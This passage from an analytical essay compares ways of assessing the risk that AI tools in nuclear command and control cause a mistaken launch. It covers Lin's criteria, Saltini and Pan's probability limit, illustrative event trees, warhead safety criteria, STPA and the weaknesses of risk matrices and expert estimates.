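The Defense Department's 2023 guide to AI risk, known as DAGR, is broader. It covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. An assessor could consider a rival's reaction under the political heading, but the guide sets no standard that nuclear applications must meet. Its status, like that of the department's AI principles, has been uncertain since the January 2026 strategy memorandum.

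The United Kingdom's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, is mainly useful for deciding who may accept a risk. It calls for senior officers responsible for AI and refers riskier projects to more senior people for approval. Lin's criteria don't cover this. If a programme manager can approve a fusion tool that meets only two criteria, the rating may make little difference.

In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress called for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. AI Frontiers lists the section among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. That may overstate the section's force, because a policy statement gives an assessor an aim but no way to test whether a fusion tool meets it. The assessment framework that the 2026 act requires could eventually supply such tests, though the requirement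 covers military AI in general.

### Whether rivals could share a scale

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also proposed testing AI according to its level of risk and managing it in tiers, but it didn't assign nuclear applications to any tier. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao urges China and the United States to move towards common technical standards for classifying risks and to agree on military uses of AI that are off limits. He admits that current ratings depend largely on the subjective judgement of experts.

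Governments have struggled to agree on much simpler texts. The final document of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Saltini's brief for the European Leadership Network. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan supported the document. China took part in the summit but didn't sign. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

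Saltini's brief also gives a reason why the American political declaration on military AI lacks a nuclear passage. US officials told her in confidence that some governments opposed to nuclear weapons feared any wording about the weapons' use would make them seem legitimate.

Lin thinks limits on AI would fail even if governments agreed on the wording, because nobody could verify compliance. He cites Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as reaching a similar conclusion. They explain why AI is hard to control but also propose steps that could improve the chances of future agreements, so they seem less pessimistic than Lin.

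Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, accepts much of Lin's argument. In his own reply to Sisson, he describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Inspectors would struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, because similar software runs on military and civilian networks. They would also struggle to tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Being open enough to solve either problem could expose military secrets.

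Kahl therefore looks for steps that would be worth taking without verification. The United States and China could exchange their principles for testing AI, and documents describing the process, without showing each other any code. They could draw up a shared list of the ways military AI fails, and notify each other of exercises that involve it. If China sent a misleading account of its testing, the United States would gain little but would still have its own tests.

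Kahl also suggests that both sides promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Lin's objection applies fully to that promise, because a state could secretly break it and the other side would lose a great deal if it had relied on it.

Officials could test a list of failure types against old false alarms without discussing any current system. Sisson suggests three technical causes of a crisis: an AI error that people can identify, an AI error that they can't, and a distorted signal. The Soviet alarm of September 1983 fits the third, because sunlight on clouds looked like missile exhaust. The failed chip at NORAD in June 1980 doesn't fit any category well, so the two sides would need to add one for ordinary hardware failures.

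The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* also argues for practical measures that don't depend on counting or eliminating anything, including human control, longer decision times, crisis communications and fail-safe reviews. It points out that states can reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear stockpiles, whereas AI is already part of intelligence, planning and cyber operations. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* project, which includes the network and a research group at Berkeley, plans to produce a menu of specific safety options for AI in nuclear operations.

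Sharing ratings would be much harder than sharing such options. The rating of a fusion tool depends on how the warning centre is wired and on whether the leader might launch before any weapon lands. Few governments would reveal either to a rival, and the rival would have little reason to believe them if they did. But the two sides could agree on the rating questions and keep their answers secret. If a fusion tool then raised a false alarm, officials using the hotline would at least share terms for describing what had gone wrong.

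## Calculating the probability of an accidental launch

States could agree on a risk threshold, a maximum acceptable probability of a given accident per year, instead of rating questions. Saltini and Pan (2024) propose this in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, giving the example of a probability of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. A state could meet the limit with any mix of AI, older software and human checks.

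Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree first on a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then on numerical limits. To find out whether it had met a limit, a state would use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the frequency of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that lead to it.

An "accidental" launch could be one that no leader ordered, or one that a leader ordered in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) calls the first kind accidental and the second inadvertent. Saltini and Pan's worked example is of the second kind, so their limit presumably covers both.

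### Prescribing a result

A promise to keep a human in the loop specifies a safeguard, whereas Saltini and Pan would specify a result. They explain the difference with a skydiving example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American civil reactors. A regulator could require every skydiver to carry a rip cord, or it could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the skydiver choose between a rip cord and an automatic device.

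Saltini and Pan argue that requiring a safeguard doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, since a human in the loop might catch nearly every error or hardly any. They also expect states to use AI in different ways, and new kinds of model failure to appear faster than anyone can write rules for them. Reactor regulators had a similar problem when companies proposed new designs that many of the old requirements didn't fit.

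They add that prescriptions would be very hard to verify for something as intangible as AI. But a rival could hardly verify a calculated probability either, so for now a state would mostly be applying the limit to itself.

### The reactor precedent

Early reactor regulators imagined severe accidents and required safeguards against them without calculating how likely each accident was. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, there was no method for quantifying the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors until the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. That study used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one failure and branches at each safeguard, with a probability on every branch. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

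In 1986 the NRC's commissioners proposed, for further study only, a benchmark for a large release of radioactive material, an average of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation. In 1993 the staff concluded that they could not develop it as intended (NRC 1998). It would have been stricter than the safety goals it was supposed to serve. Saltini and Pan give a more encouraging account, writing that regulators later refined the benchmark into more practical standards.

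The commissioners also ruled in 1990 that such calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, but they accepted a figure of 1 in 10,000 per year for severe damage to a reactor's core as a benchmark for judging whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. NRC (1995) lists several rules based partly on risk calculations, including one on station blackout, in which a plant loses its normal and backup AC power. The calculations therefore affected what reactors had to do, but no reactor had to meet a particular risk figure to get its licence. Saltini and Pan's limit would be more demanding, because a state that exceeded it would have to rearrange its command system.

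The NRC's expert advisers also doubted that anyone could demonstrate very small probabilities. In 1980 they proposed separate limits for the melting of a reactor's fuel and for a large release after it had melted. They did so partly because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to show that melting was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times Saltini and Pan's figure.

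### Where the number comes from

The reactor goals were based on the NRC's 1986 decision that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Saltini and Pan offer 1 in 10,000,000 only as an example and give no such basis for it.

If a mistaken launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, a launch probability exactly at the limit would mean an average of ten deaths a year. Few people would judge a nuclear war by that average, even though it sounds tolerable, and the reactor advisers' 1980 proposal gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The limit also applies to each state separately, so if all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the limit, the probability of a mistaken launch by at least one of them would be about 9 in 10,000,000 per year.

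In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that society should set risk thresholds through democratic deliberation. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for reactors, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with quantifying the risk. They object that AI companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable in military AI. Even a democratic decision about the acceptable risk of a nuclear launch would leave out most of the people at risk, since they live in other countries.

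Saltini and Pan accept that the lowest achievable probability of an accidental launch might still be too high. They think calculating it would be worthwhile even then, because the result would show that a promise of human control was inadequate.

### A worked event tree

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree that starts when an AI hallucinates, or makes up, threat data. Redundant systems might correct the data automatically, or operators might check it against the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false threat leads to a recommendation to strike.

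The original branches have no probabilities, so the numbers in this example are invented. False threat data enters the system 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Redundant systems miss it 1 time in 100, operators miss 1 in 20 of the errors that get past those systems, and the leader acts on 1 in 100 of the false warnings that get past the operators.

| Where the false data ends up | Calculation | Frequency per year | About once every |
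|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant systems correct it | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | 10 years |
| Operators catch it | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00095 | 1,050 years |
| The leader decides not to launch | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0000495 | 20,200 years |
| The leader launches | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 2 million years |

The last row is 5 in 10,000,000 per year. That is five times the limit, although every safeguard in the tree looks fairly good.

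If the operators see only what the AI shows them and so miss half of the errors that reach them, the frequency rises tenfold, to 50 in 10,000,000, even though a human is in the loop in both versions. Automation bias could raise the operators' error rate in the same way without any change to the equipment.

The operators' figure has to be the chance that they miss an error that the redundant systems have already missed. Those errors are probably harder to spot than average, so testers who measured the operators on a random sample of errors would put too small a number in the tree.

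### Getting below the limit

The next table shows the effect of improving one number tenfold.

| Change | Operators have direct sensor feeds | Operators see only the AI's picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times the limit | 50 times the limit |
| False data enters once a century | Half the limit | 5 times the limit |
| Redundant systems miss 1 in 1,000 | Half the limit | 5 times the limit |
| The leader acts on 1 in 1,000 | Half the limit | 5 times the limit |
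| Any two of these changes | One-twentieth of the limit | Half the limit |

A warning centre that has kept its direct feeds needs only one of the changes, while a centre without them needs two. Restoring the feeds isn't enough by itself, because it only brings the risk back to five times the limit.

The three changes have the same effect on the calculated probability, but they require very different work. Developers would have to improve the model to reduce the false data, or build a better independent check to catch more of it. A president could reduce the last number without any change to software, by adopting a policy of waiting for stronger evidence before launching. A state could also take the AI out of the warning chain, which would eliminate this starting event, though whatever replaced the AI would make its own errors.

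The limit applies to all causes of a mistaken launch combined. If there are ten possible causes, including false data from the AI, and each would produce launches at half the limit, the total is five times the limit. The analyst therefore needs a complete list of causes, because any cause left out is treated as having zero probability.

Shared causes are another problem, as they were for paired sensors. Suppose that 1 false report in 1,000 has a cause that defeats both the redundant systems and the operators, such as an update that corrupts every display. This adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000,000 per year, which is twice the original total. Making the redundant systems ten times better would not bring the total under the limit, because the shared cause alone is ten times the limit.

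### Thirty million years without an accident

A state can't show that it meets the limit by running its system and waiting. If the probability of an accident is p per year, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000,000, the state would need about 30 million system-years without an accident. Nine nuclear-armed states together would need more than three million years to reach that total, and they would have to keep the same systems throughout.

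No nuclear weapon has ever been launched by accident or miscalculation, as Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record*, but that record is short. Barrett and colleagues apply the same test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which there was no inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. This gives an upper bound of about 8% per year on the probability of such a war, which is 800,000 times Saltini and Pan's limit.

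Analysts can estimate the probability of an accidental launch by testing parts of the system separately and multiplying their failure rates. If operators caught all of about 60 planted errors, that would support the claim that they miss no more than 1 in 20. The redundant systems would have to catch all of about 300 to support a miss rate of no more than 1 in 100. A warning centre could run that many tests.

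Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the tests resemble real conditions, each probability is estimated given the failures before it, and the parts haven't changed since they were tested. Tests can't supply the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false warning. Estimating it would take about 300 false warnings that a president believed to be real, and a president in an exercise knows that the attack is simulated.

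### Limits for warheads

The United States has had numerical limits on the probability of an accidental warhead detonation since 1968. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts their history from the viewpoint of an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons.

An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions if they were about as rare as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating the probability in several ways, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime.

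Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter with what engineers now call the Walske criteria. Before a warhead receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the probability that faulty components will detonate it must not exceed:

- 1 in 1,000,000,000 over the warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- 1 in 1,000,000 per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash.

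The second figure assumes that the accident has already happened, so a safer aircraft doesn't improve a warhead's score. Neither figure includes the chance that a leader orders a launch by mistake.

Sandia's safety engineers soon found they couldn't prove either number from experience. Warheads had been in too few accidents, and the possible accidents were too varied. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single switch prevented a detonation. Multiplying four small failure probabilities beforehand would have given a minute result, but one event defeated three of the mechanisms.

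The engineers then burned and crushed components and found that many of their assumptions were wrong. Circuit boards could melt and make new connections, and an impact could force switches closed. So they designed parts that fail predictably. A "strong link" is a switch that stays in its safe position when damaged and lets an arming signal through only after receiving a specific complex pattern. A "weak link" is a part the warhead needs in order to detonate, built to fail permanently in a fire before the strong link does.

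If two safety subsystems each fail 1 time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. With a third, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000,000,000. Weaver warns that this calculation holds only if the subsystems fail independently, which becomes harder to ensure as a design gets more complicated. In 1990, only half the stockpile had the new safety parts, more than 20 years after engineers first recommended them.

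The warhead engineers could justify very small probabilities because they understood how their parts failed. They know the temperature at which a weak link melts, but nobody can specify with similar precision when a learned model will fail. A command system could still apply their approach by surrounding the model with simpler parts that engineers could test much more thoroughly. For example, a small device could block any alert from the AI unless a satellite and a radar had each reported a launch separately.

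### The 2013 estimate of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the risk from existing warning systems by building a fault tree for a US or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. They based the tree on NORAD's three stages of response. A signal from one sensor prompts a missile display conference. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm it, officers hold a threat assessment conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, they hold a missile attack conference that includes the president.

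Published records for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, 999 in total. Over those seven years, six went on to the second stage and none reached the third. The invented event tree above covers only one source of error, but it still looks optimistic compared with this record, since its false data gets past the redundant systems only once in 1,000 years.

Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate, and multiplied that rate by the probability of each later step. They assumed that leaders might act on weaker evidence in a crisis, possibly a single unresolved signal. Their most likely value for the chance of a US-Russian crisis was 2% a year, based on one such crisis in 50 years, the Cuban missile crisis. Because most inputs were uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times, drawing a value for each uncertain input from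 a range.

| Annual probability of inadvertent war | If leaders might launch at any time | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, but even the lowest figure in the table, 0.00001, is 100 times Saltini and Pan's limit. The model doesn't include AI, so if it is even roughly right, existing systems already exceed the limit. An AI tool that halved the risk would meet Saltini and Pan's general goal of not increasing it, but the system would still exceed their limit. A state would have to decide which standard a new tool must meet.

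The estimate is high partly because there is so little evidence about what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues know of one false alarm that reached a leader for a decision, in 1995, when Russia's warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. Russia did not launch. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability as equally likely and then adjust for the cases observed. After n cases without a launch, this gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 3 after one case. In the invented event tree, using 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 100 for the probability that the leader launches would raise the result from five times the limit to about 167 times.

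Under the formula, halving the number of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half, because each harmless alarm is also evidence that the safeguards work. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of leaders' decisions may be the weakest part of the model. They also had to use American data for Russia, and NORAD has not published its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

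They advise readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values. The model can, for example, compare ways of reducing the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. If both took their forces off alert half the time, and neither could tell when the other had done so, it would fall to 0.005. The ranking of these options could be right even if all three numbers are too high.

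### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Some engineers look for dangerous situations without calculating how likely they are. One method for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Engineers used it early on to find out how the US missile defence system, then about to be deployed, might launch an interceptor by mistake. The system linked radars, satellites, command centres and interceptors, many of them designed separately.

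An STPA team works in four steps:

1. It names the accident to prevent, and the conditions that could lead to it.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what can give each command, and what information comes back.
3. It asks how each command could be dangerous.
4. It works out how each dangerous command could come about, including when nothing has broken.

Leveson reports that the missile defence team found so many ways to launch an interceptor by mistake that deployment and testing were delayed by six months. In many of them, every component worked as designed. Suppose a crew enables the interceptors for a drill and a radar plays back recorded missile tracks. If the battle-management software has no record of the drill, it may correctly calculate an interception and order a launch. An event tree that starts from a component failure would miss this launch because no component failed.

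In the third step, the team considers four ways in which a command can be dangerous. For an AI tool that combines warning data and issues attack alerts, they might look like this:

| How the alert could be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| The tool doesn't issue it when it should | The tool takes a real launch for part of an exercise |
| The tool issues it when it shouldn't | Test data reaches the live feed |
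| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A commander sees the alert before the radar report that contradicts it |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | One headquarters still shows the alert after officers elsewhere have cancelled it |

The second row is close to what happened at NORAD in November 1979. The team would write a requirement for each row, for example that all test data must carry a label that keeps it out of live alerts.

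STPA suits new AI tools because a team can apply it to a design before anyone has measured an error rate. But it produces a list of problems to fix, and doesn't show how much risk would remain after engineers fixed them, or which ten of 100 problems matter most if there is only money to fix ten. An analyst could use the list to choose starting events for an event tree, but would then have to find a probability for every branch.

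## Judgement or calculation

Lin proposes that officials judge an application by the criteria it meets, while Saltini and Pan propose calculating the probability of an accidental launch and keeping it below a limit. Governments have not settled on either approach. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) notes that states have no shared risk framework for military AI, and so no common standards for assessing its dangers.

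### Whether the criteria share a scale

Lin's main argument for judgement, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is that his criteria have no common measure. The event tree for false threat data provides one for some of them, the expected number of mistaken launches. If ten more minutes of review cut the share of errors that operators miss from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, that number would halve. An independent device that stopped half of the remaining false warnings would have the same effect, so in this tree the two are worth the same. Analysts can compare time for review, separability and damage limitation in this way because each can keep an error from becoming a launch.

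Ground truth and a civilian counterpart mainly affect how much anyone knows about the error rates, rather than stopping errors directly. Two fusion tools might each have an estimated error rate of 1 in 100, one based on hundreds of tests against known answers and the other on an engineer's guess. The tree would give both the same result. An analyst could put a wider range around the second result, but someone would still have to judge how much uncertainty to accept. Lin is right that the six criteria don't reduce to one number, but some of them can be traded against each other.

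### Too little failure data

Sisson writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, which is a crisis between states that starts with a technical failure or dangerous use of military AI. In his reply, Sun Chenghao calls the probability "incalculable" because there is too little data on how AI fails in real military settings.

A lack of past accidents doesn't by itself rule out calculating the risk. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method can estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet occurred and reveal paths to nuclear use that people would otherwise overlook. But Hellman sees significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence and thinks it needs much more research.

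The method still needs data on each step, and AI makes some of those data hard to collect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that modern military AI can change its behaviour in response to new inputs and that its performance can decline after deployment, so a measured error rate may be wrong within months. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, add that a model can perform as well as people on average and still make errors that look nonsensical to them. How often officers catch a colleague's mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how often they would catch the model's.

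Saltini and Pan argue for calculation because AI is opaque. They reason that if nobody can trace a fault through a model step by step, engineers have to assess its failures statistically. This works for a component that testers can run thousands of times, but not for a president's response to a false warning.

Sun also wants standardised, data-driven ratings, because current ones rely largely on experts' subjective opinions. This seems to conflict with his view that the probability cannot be calculated, but the error logs he proposes would begin to supply the missing data. After several years, a warning centre might know how often its fusion tool raised a false alarm and how often officers caught the error.

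RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that even reliable systems with responsible operators can create pressure for visible action before anyone has understood a warning. It recommends procedures that distinguish internal alerts and reversible preparations from movements that an adversary can see. An event tree that starts with a hallucination would leave out cases where a correct warning leads a commander to act too soon.

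### Counting scenarios and ranking by maturity

Sisson begins with the usual formula, in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. Because there is no accepted way to estimate the probability, she describes two other ways for governments to decide what to regulate first.

Analysts could weight each category of military AI, such as surveillance or command and control, by counting the foreseeable scenarios in which it might cause a crisis. Sisson acknowledges that nobody can foresee every scenario, so the weights would be incomplete. Counting also ignores how likely each scenario is. Suppose analysts list ten ways a logistics tool could start a crisis, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 per year, and one way a warning tool could, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. The logistics tool would get ten times the weight, although the warning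 tool is about ten times as likely to start a crisis. The count also depends on how finely analysts divide the scenarios. Sunlight on clouds, a failed chip and stray test data could be listed as three scenarios or as one "false alarm".

Governments could instead rank technologies by maturity, meaning how soon they will be ready for use in a military system. Analysts would have to predict how products will develop and keep updating those predictions. Sun considers this perhaps the most practical method, but warns that an immature technology could suddenly advance and come into use. Maturity also doesn't measure harm, since a word processor's auto-complete is among the most mature forms of military AI but poses little danger. Sisson would let governments combine either ranking with the severity of the effects on civilians.

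Sun suggests a hybrid approach, in which governments deal with mature applications first and keep monitoring emerging ones. For example, they might start with sensor fusion while watching for progress in finding submarines. This helps them decide where to start, but not which of the two applications is more dangerous.

Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than another, and says in her closing comment that her model is not meant to prove or predict anything. In a November 2025 reply, Xiao Qian values the exercise as a technical subject that two governments that distrust each other could begin to discuss. A ranking could be good enough to set the agenda for those talks but much too crude for deciding whether to install a warning tool.

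### How a risk matrix can misrank hazards

Many organisations use a risk matrix, which is a compromise between judgement and calculation. An assessor assigns each hazard a likelihood category and a severity category, and a grid converts the two into a rating such as "medium" or "high". The US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882, uses this approach.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from the risk analyst Cox, based on an earlier edition of that standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The first leak counts as negligible in severity and gets a medium rating, while the second gets a high rating. But the first loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

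Cox's 2008 critique describes a worse problem, which arises when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. The next table illustrates this problem with invented numbers. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The grid rates a hazard low if both are low, and medium if only one is high.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
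|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.4 (low) | 0.35 (low) | Low | 0.14 |
| C | 0.6 (high) | 0.15 (low) | Medium | 0.09 |

Hazard B has the lowest rating but the highest risk, so picking hazards at random would work better than following the grid. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases and says these cases may be common in practice. Nuclear command and control is probably one of them, because small faults happen all the time and catastrophic ones hardly ever.

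The matrix has a reasonable defence, which is that an assessor who gives catastrophic errors their own category may be making a deliberate choice about values. Fuel leaks add up, so a frequent small leak can be worse than a rare large one, but no number of wasted fans adds up to a nuclear war. Lin's list has no column for likelihood, so it isn't a risk matrix either, but its yes-or-no marks discard information in the same way, and counting them can mislead for similar reasons.

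### How far to trust experts' estimates

When analysts lack data, they usually ask experts. The National Academies say that expert opinion is often the only source available for some parts of nuclear risk, and that analysts need to know what biases it might introduce. Empirical studies have found that experts predict political events and conflicts poorly. Whether a leader would launch in response to a false warning is that kind of question, and no leader has ever done so, so nobody can check the experts' answers against outcomes.

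Suppose three experts estimate the chance that the leader launches at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. In the event tree with direct sensor feeds, the resulting risks are 50 times, 5 times and half of Saltini and Pan's limit. The system can therefore pass or fail depending on which expert the analyst asks. The method of combining the estimates also matters, because their average, about 1 in 27, gives a risk 18.5 times the limit, while the middle estimate gives 5 times.

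Officials who rely on judgement have similar problems. In a 2024 follow-up, the National Academies found that US decision-makers commonly use "intelligence-informed leadership judgment", along with worst-case or most-likely scenarios. But US intelligence agencies, for long-standing oversight reasons, don't analyse how adversaries' plans interact with American ones. Officials assessing a new tool for tracking missiles might know a lot about China's missiles but very little about how China would react to the tool.

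Scouras, in *Reflections*, considers four ways of estimating how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail: case studies, expert opinion, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory. He concludes that each is useful but none is enough alone. The book he edited, according to the chapter summaries, recommends questioning experts formally, by planning the questions in advance, trying to reduce bias and recording uncertainty. This can make the answers more careful, but it can't make up for experience that no expert has.

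### Comparing designs of one system

The three experts' disagreement matters much less for deciding which of two designs is safer. The next table uses their estimates for a warning centre with direct sensor feeds and for one where operators see only the AI's picture.

| Chance that the leader launches | Direct feeds | Only the AI's picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 times the limit | 500 times the limit |
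| 1 in 100 | 5 times the limit | 50 times the limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half the limit | 5 times the limit |

Removing the feeds makes a mistaken launch ten times as likely whichever expert is right, because the leader's behaviour is the same in both designs and cancels out of the comparison. This helps explain why the National Academies concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones, and easier to communicate. The committee also thought that narrow questions about a country's own systems, such as whether the communications in a nuclear command system work as intended, could be easier to assess than the overall risk of nuclear war.

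The cancellation fails if a design changes how the leader behaves. Suppose a new display halves the number of false warnings but looks so convincing that the leader is three times as likely to act on each one that remains. Mistaken launches would become 1.5 times as likely. Analysts could miss this if they tested only the software.

Lin's criteria can also be used to pick the better of two designs when the only difference is that one has direct feeds. But they don't measure whether the feeds make a mistaken launch ten times less likely or only slightly less, which matters to a commander deciding whether to pay for them.

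### Choosing among applications

Comparing different applications is harder because they have fewer factors in common that cancel out. The risk from a data-fusion tool depends on how a leader responds to warnings, while the risk from personnel screening depends on how often an unfit person gets near a weapon and tries to misuse it. An analyst would need reasonable estimates of both to rank the two by calculation.

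Rough bounds may be enough to rank applications by risk. A National Academies committee describes a method in which the analyst starts with extreme upper and lower limits for a risk, then narrows them until the remaining values can't easily be ruled out. If one application's whole range lies below another's, the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's best guess. If the ranges overlap, the analyst should leave the two unranked. The committee cautions that this approach relies on experts' intuition and has not been widely tested.

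Lin's criteria do about as well here, with far less work. They easily separate a fan forecast from a real-time strike recommendation but leave some of the closer pairs unsettled, as the rough bounds probably would. Neither method is enough to decide what to buy. The National Academies stress that a decision can't rest on risk information alone, because it also depends on preferences, attitudes to risk, budgets and the law.

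### Declaring a system acceptable

Saltini and Pan warn that pledges of human control can create a false sense of security, and Lin's list could do the same. An application could meet four or even five of its criteria and still be too dangerous to use. Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before the application can be called acceptable.

Khlaaf and West argue that the rush to adopt military AI is weakening the thresholds that safety engineers already use. They say AI companies use competition with China to justify moving fast, and replace tests for a specific job with general tests of what a model can do. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. The Defense Department set up Task Force Lima to develop ways of evaluating the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots. Khlaaf and West complain that the task force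 adopted the companies' approach and ended by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

They use safety integrity levels as an example of an established standard. These levels measure how often a safety function fails when someone needs it:

| Level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

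If false threat data entered a warning system once a decade, the safeguards together would have to fail no more than 1 time in 1,000,000 to meet Saltini and Pan's limit. The best figure in the table is 1 in 100,000, so no single safeguard at these levels would be enough. If the scale applied to people, operators who miss 1 error in 20 would be at the lowest level.

A fixed threshold makes it harder for officials to lower their standards quietly once they have a product they want to use. But a project's supporters can adjust the inputs instead. Changing the estimate of the leader's response from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 moves the risk in the example from five times the limit to half of it. Someone independent of the project would have to choose the inputs as well as the threshold.

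Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the measure of acceptable risk, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that it shouldn't decide whether a system is safe enough, since the people the system replaces may not have been safe enough either, but their argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore the comparison altogether. If a fusion tool halved the number of mistaken launches, a state would have good reason to install it, even if the whole warning system still exceeded the limit on acceptable risk.

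It is much easier to show by calculation that a system is unacceptable than to show that it is acceptable. In the centre where operators see only the AI's picture, false threat data alone put the risk at 50 times the limit. If the estimates are roughly right, the analyst can reject that design without studying any other cause. To approve a design, the analyst has to include every cause. The National Academies say that a reliable analysis needs a realistic and, in principle, complete description of the paths to the outcome.

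That requirement is hard to meet for nuclear war. The National Academies committee identified seven classes of scenario (preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed) and warned that these might not cover everything. A limit on accidental launches would deal mainly with the last three. A tool that made false warnings rarer but tempted a rival to strike first could therefore meet the limit and still make war more likely. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, would cover such a tool, but it would be even harder to calculate whether a system met it.

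Saltini and Pan also acknowledge that the method is weak on human, organisational and cultural causes of accidents. Reactor regulators therefore still rely on several layers of safeguards, and Saltini and Pan want the same for nuclear command. The regulators have also kept some prescriptive rules because they can't always define objective performance criteria. So Saltini and Pan's position is closer to Lin's than it first appears. A state could set a limit and still require direct sensor feeds as one of the safeguards.

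Saltini and Pan argue that even a failed attempt to quantify the risk would be worthwhile, because it would show that promising human control is inadequate. Lin shows much of this without numbers, using the example of a leader who knows only what an automated chain has provided. A failed calculation would add to this if it showed which probabilities nobody could estimate. An official who learned that the result depended almost entirely on a guess about the president would have a good reason to keep doubtful warnings from reaching the president.

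### A checklist before the calculation

Analysts can't build an event tree for every piece of software in nuclear command and control, so it makes sense to screen applications with a checklist first. Saltini and Pan would consider both where an AI system is used, from low-stakes communications work to strike recommendations, and how reliable the model is. Their method already includes something like Lin's first criterion.

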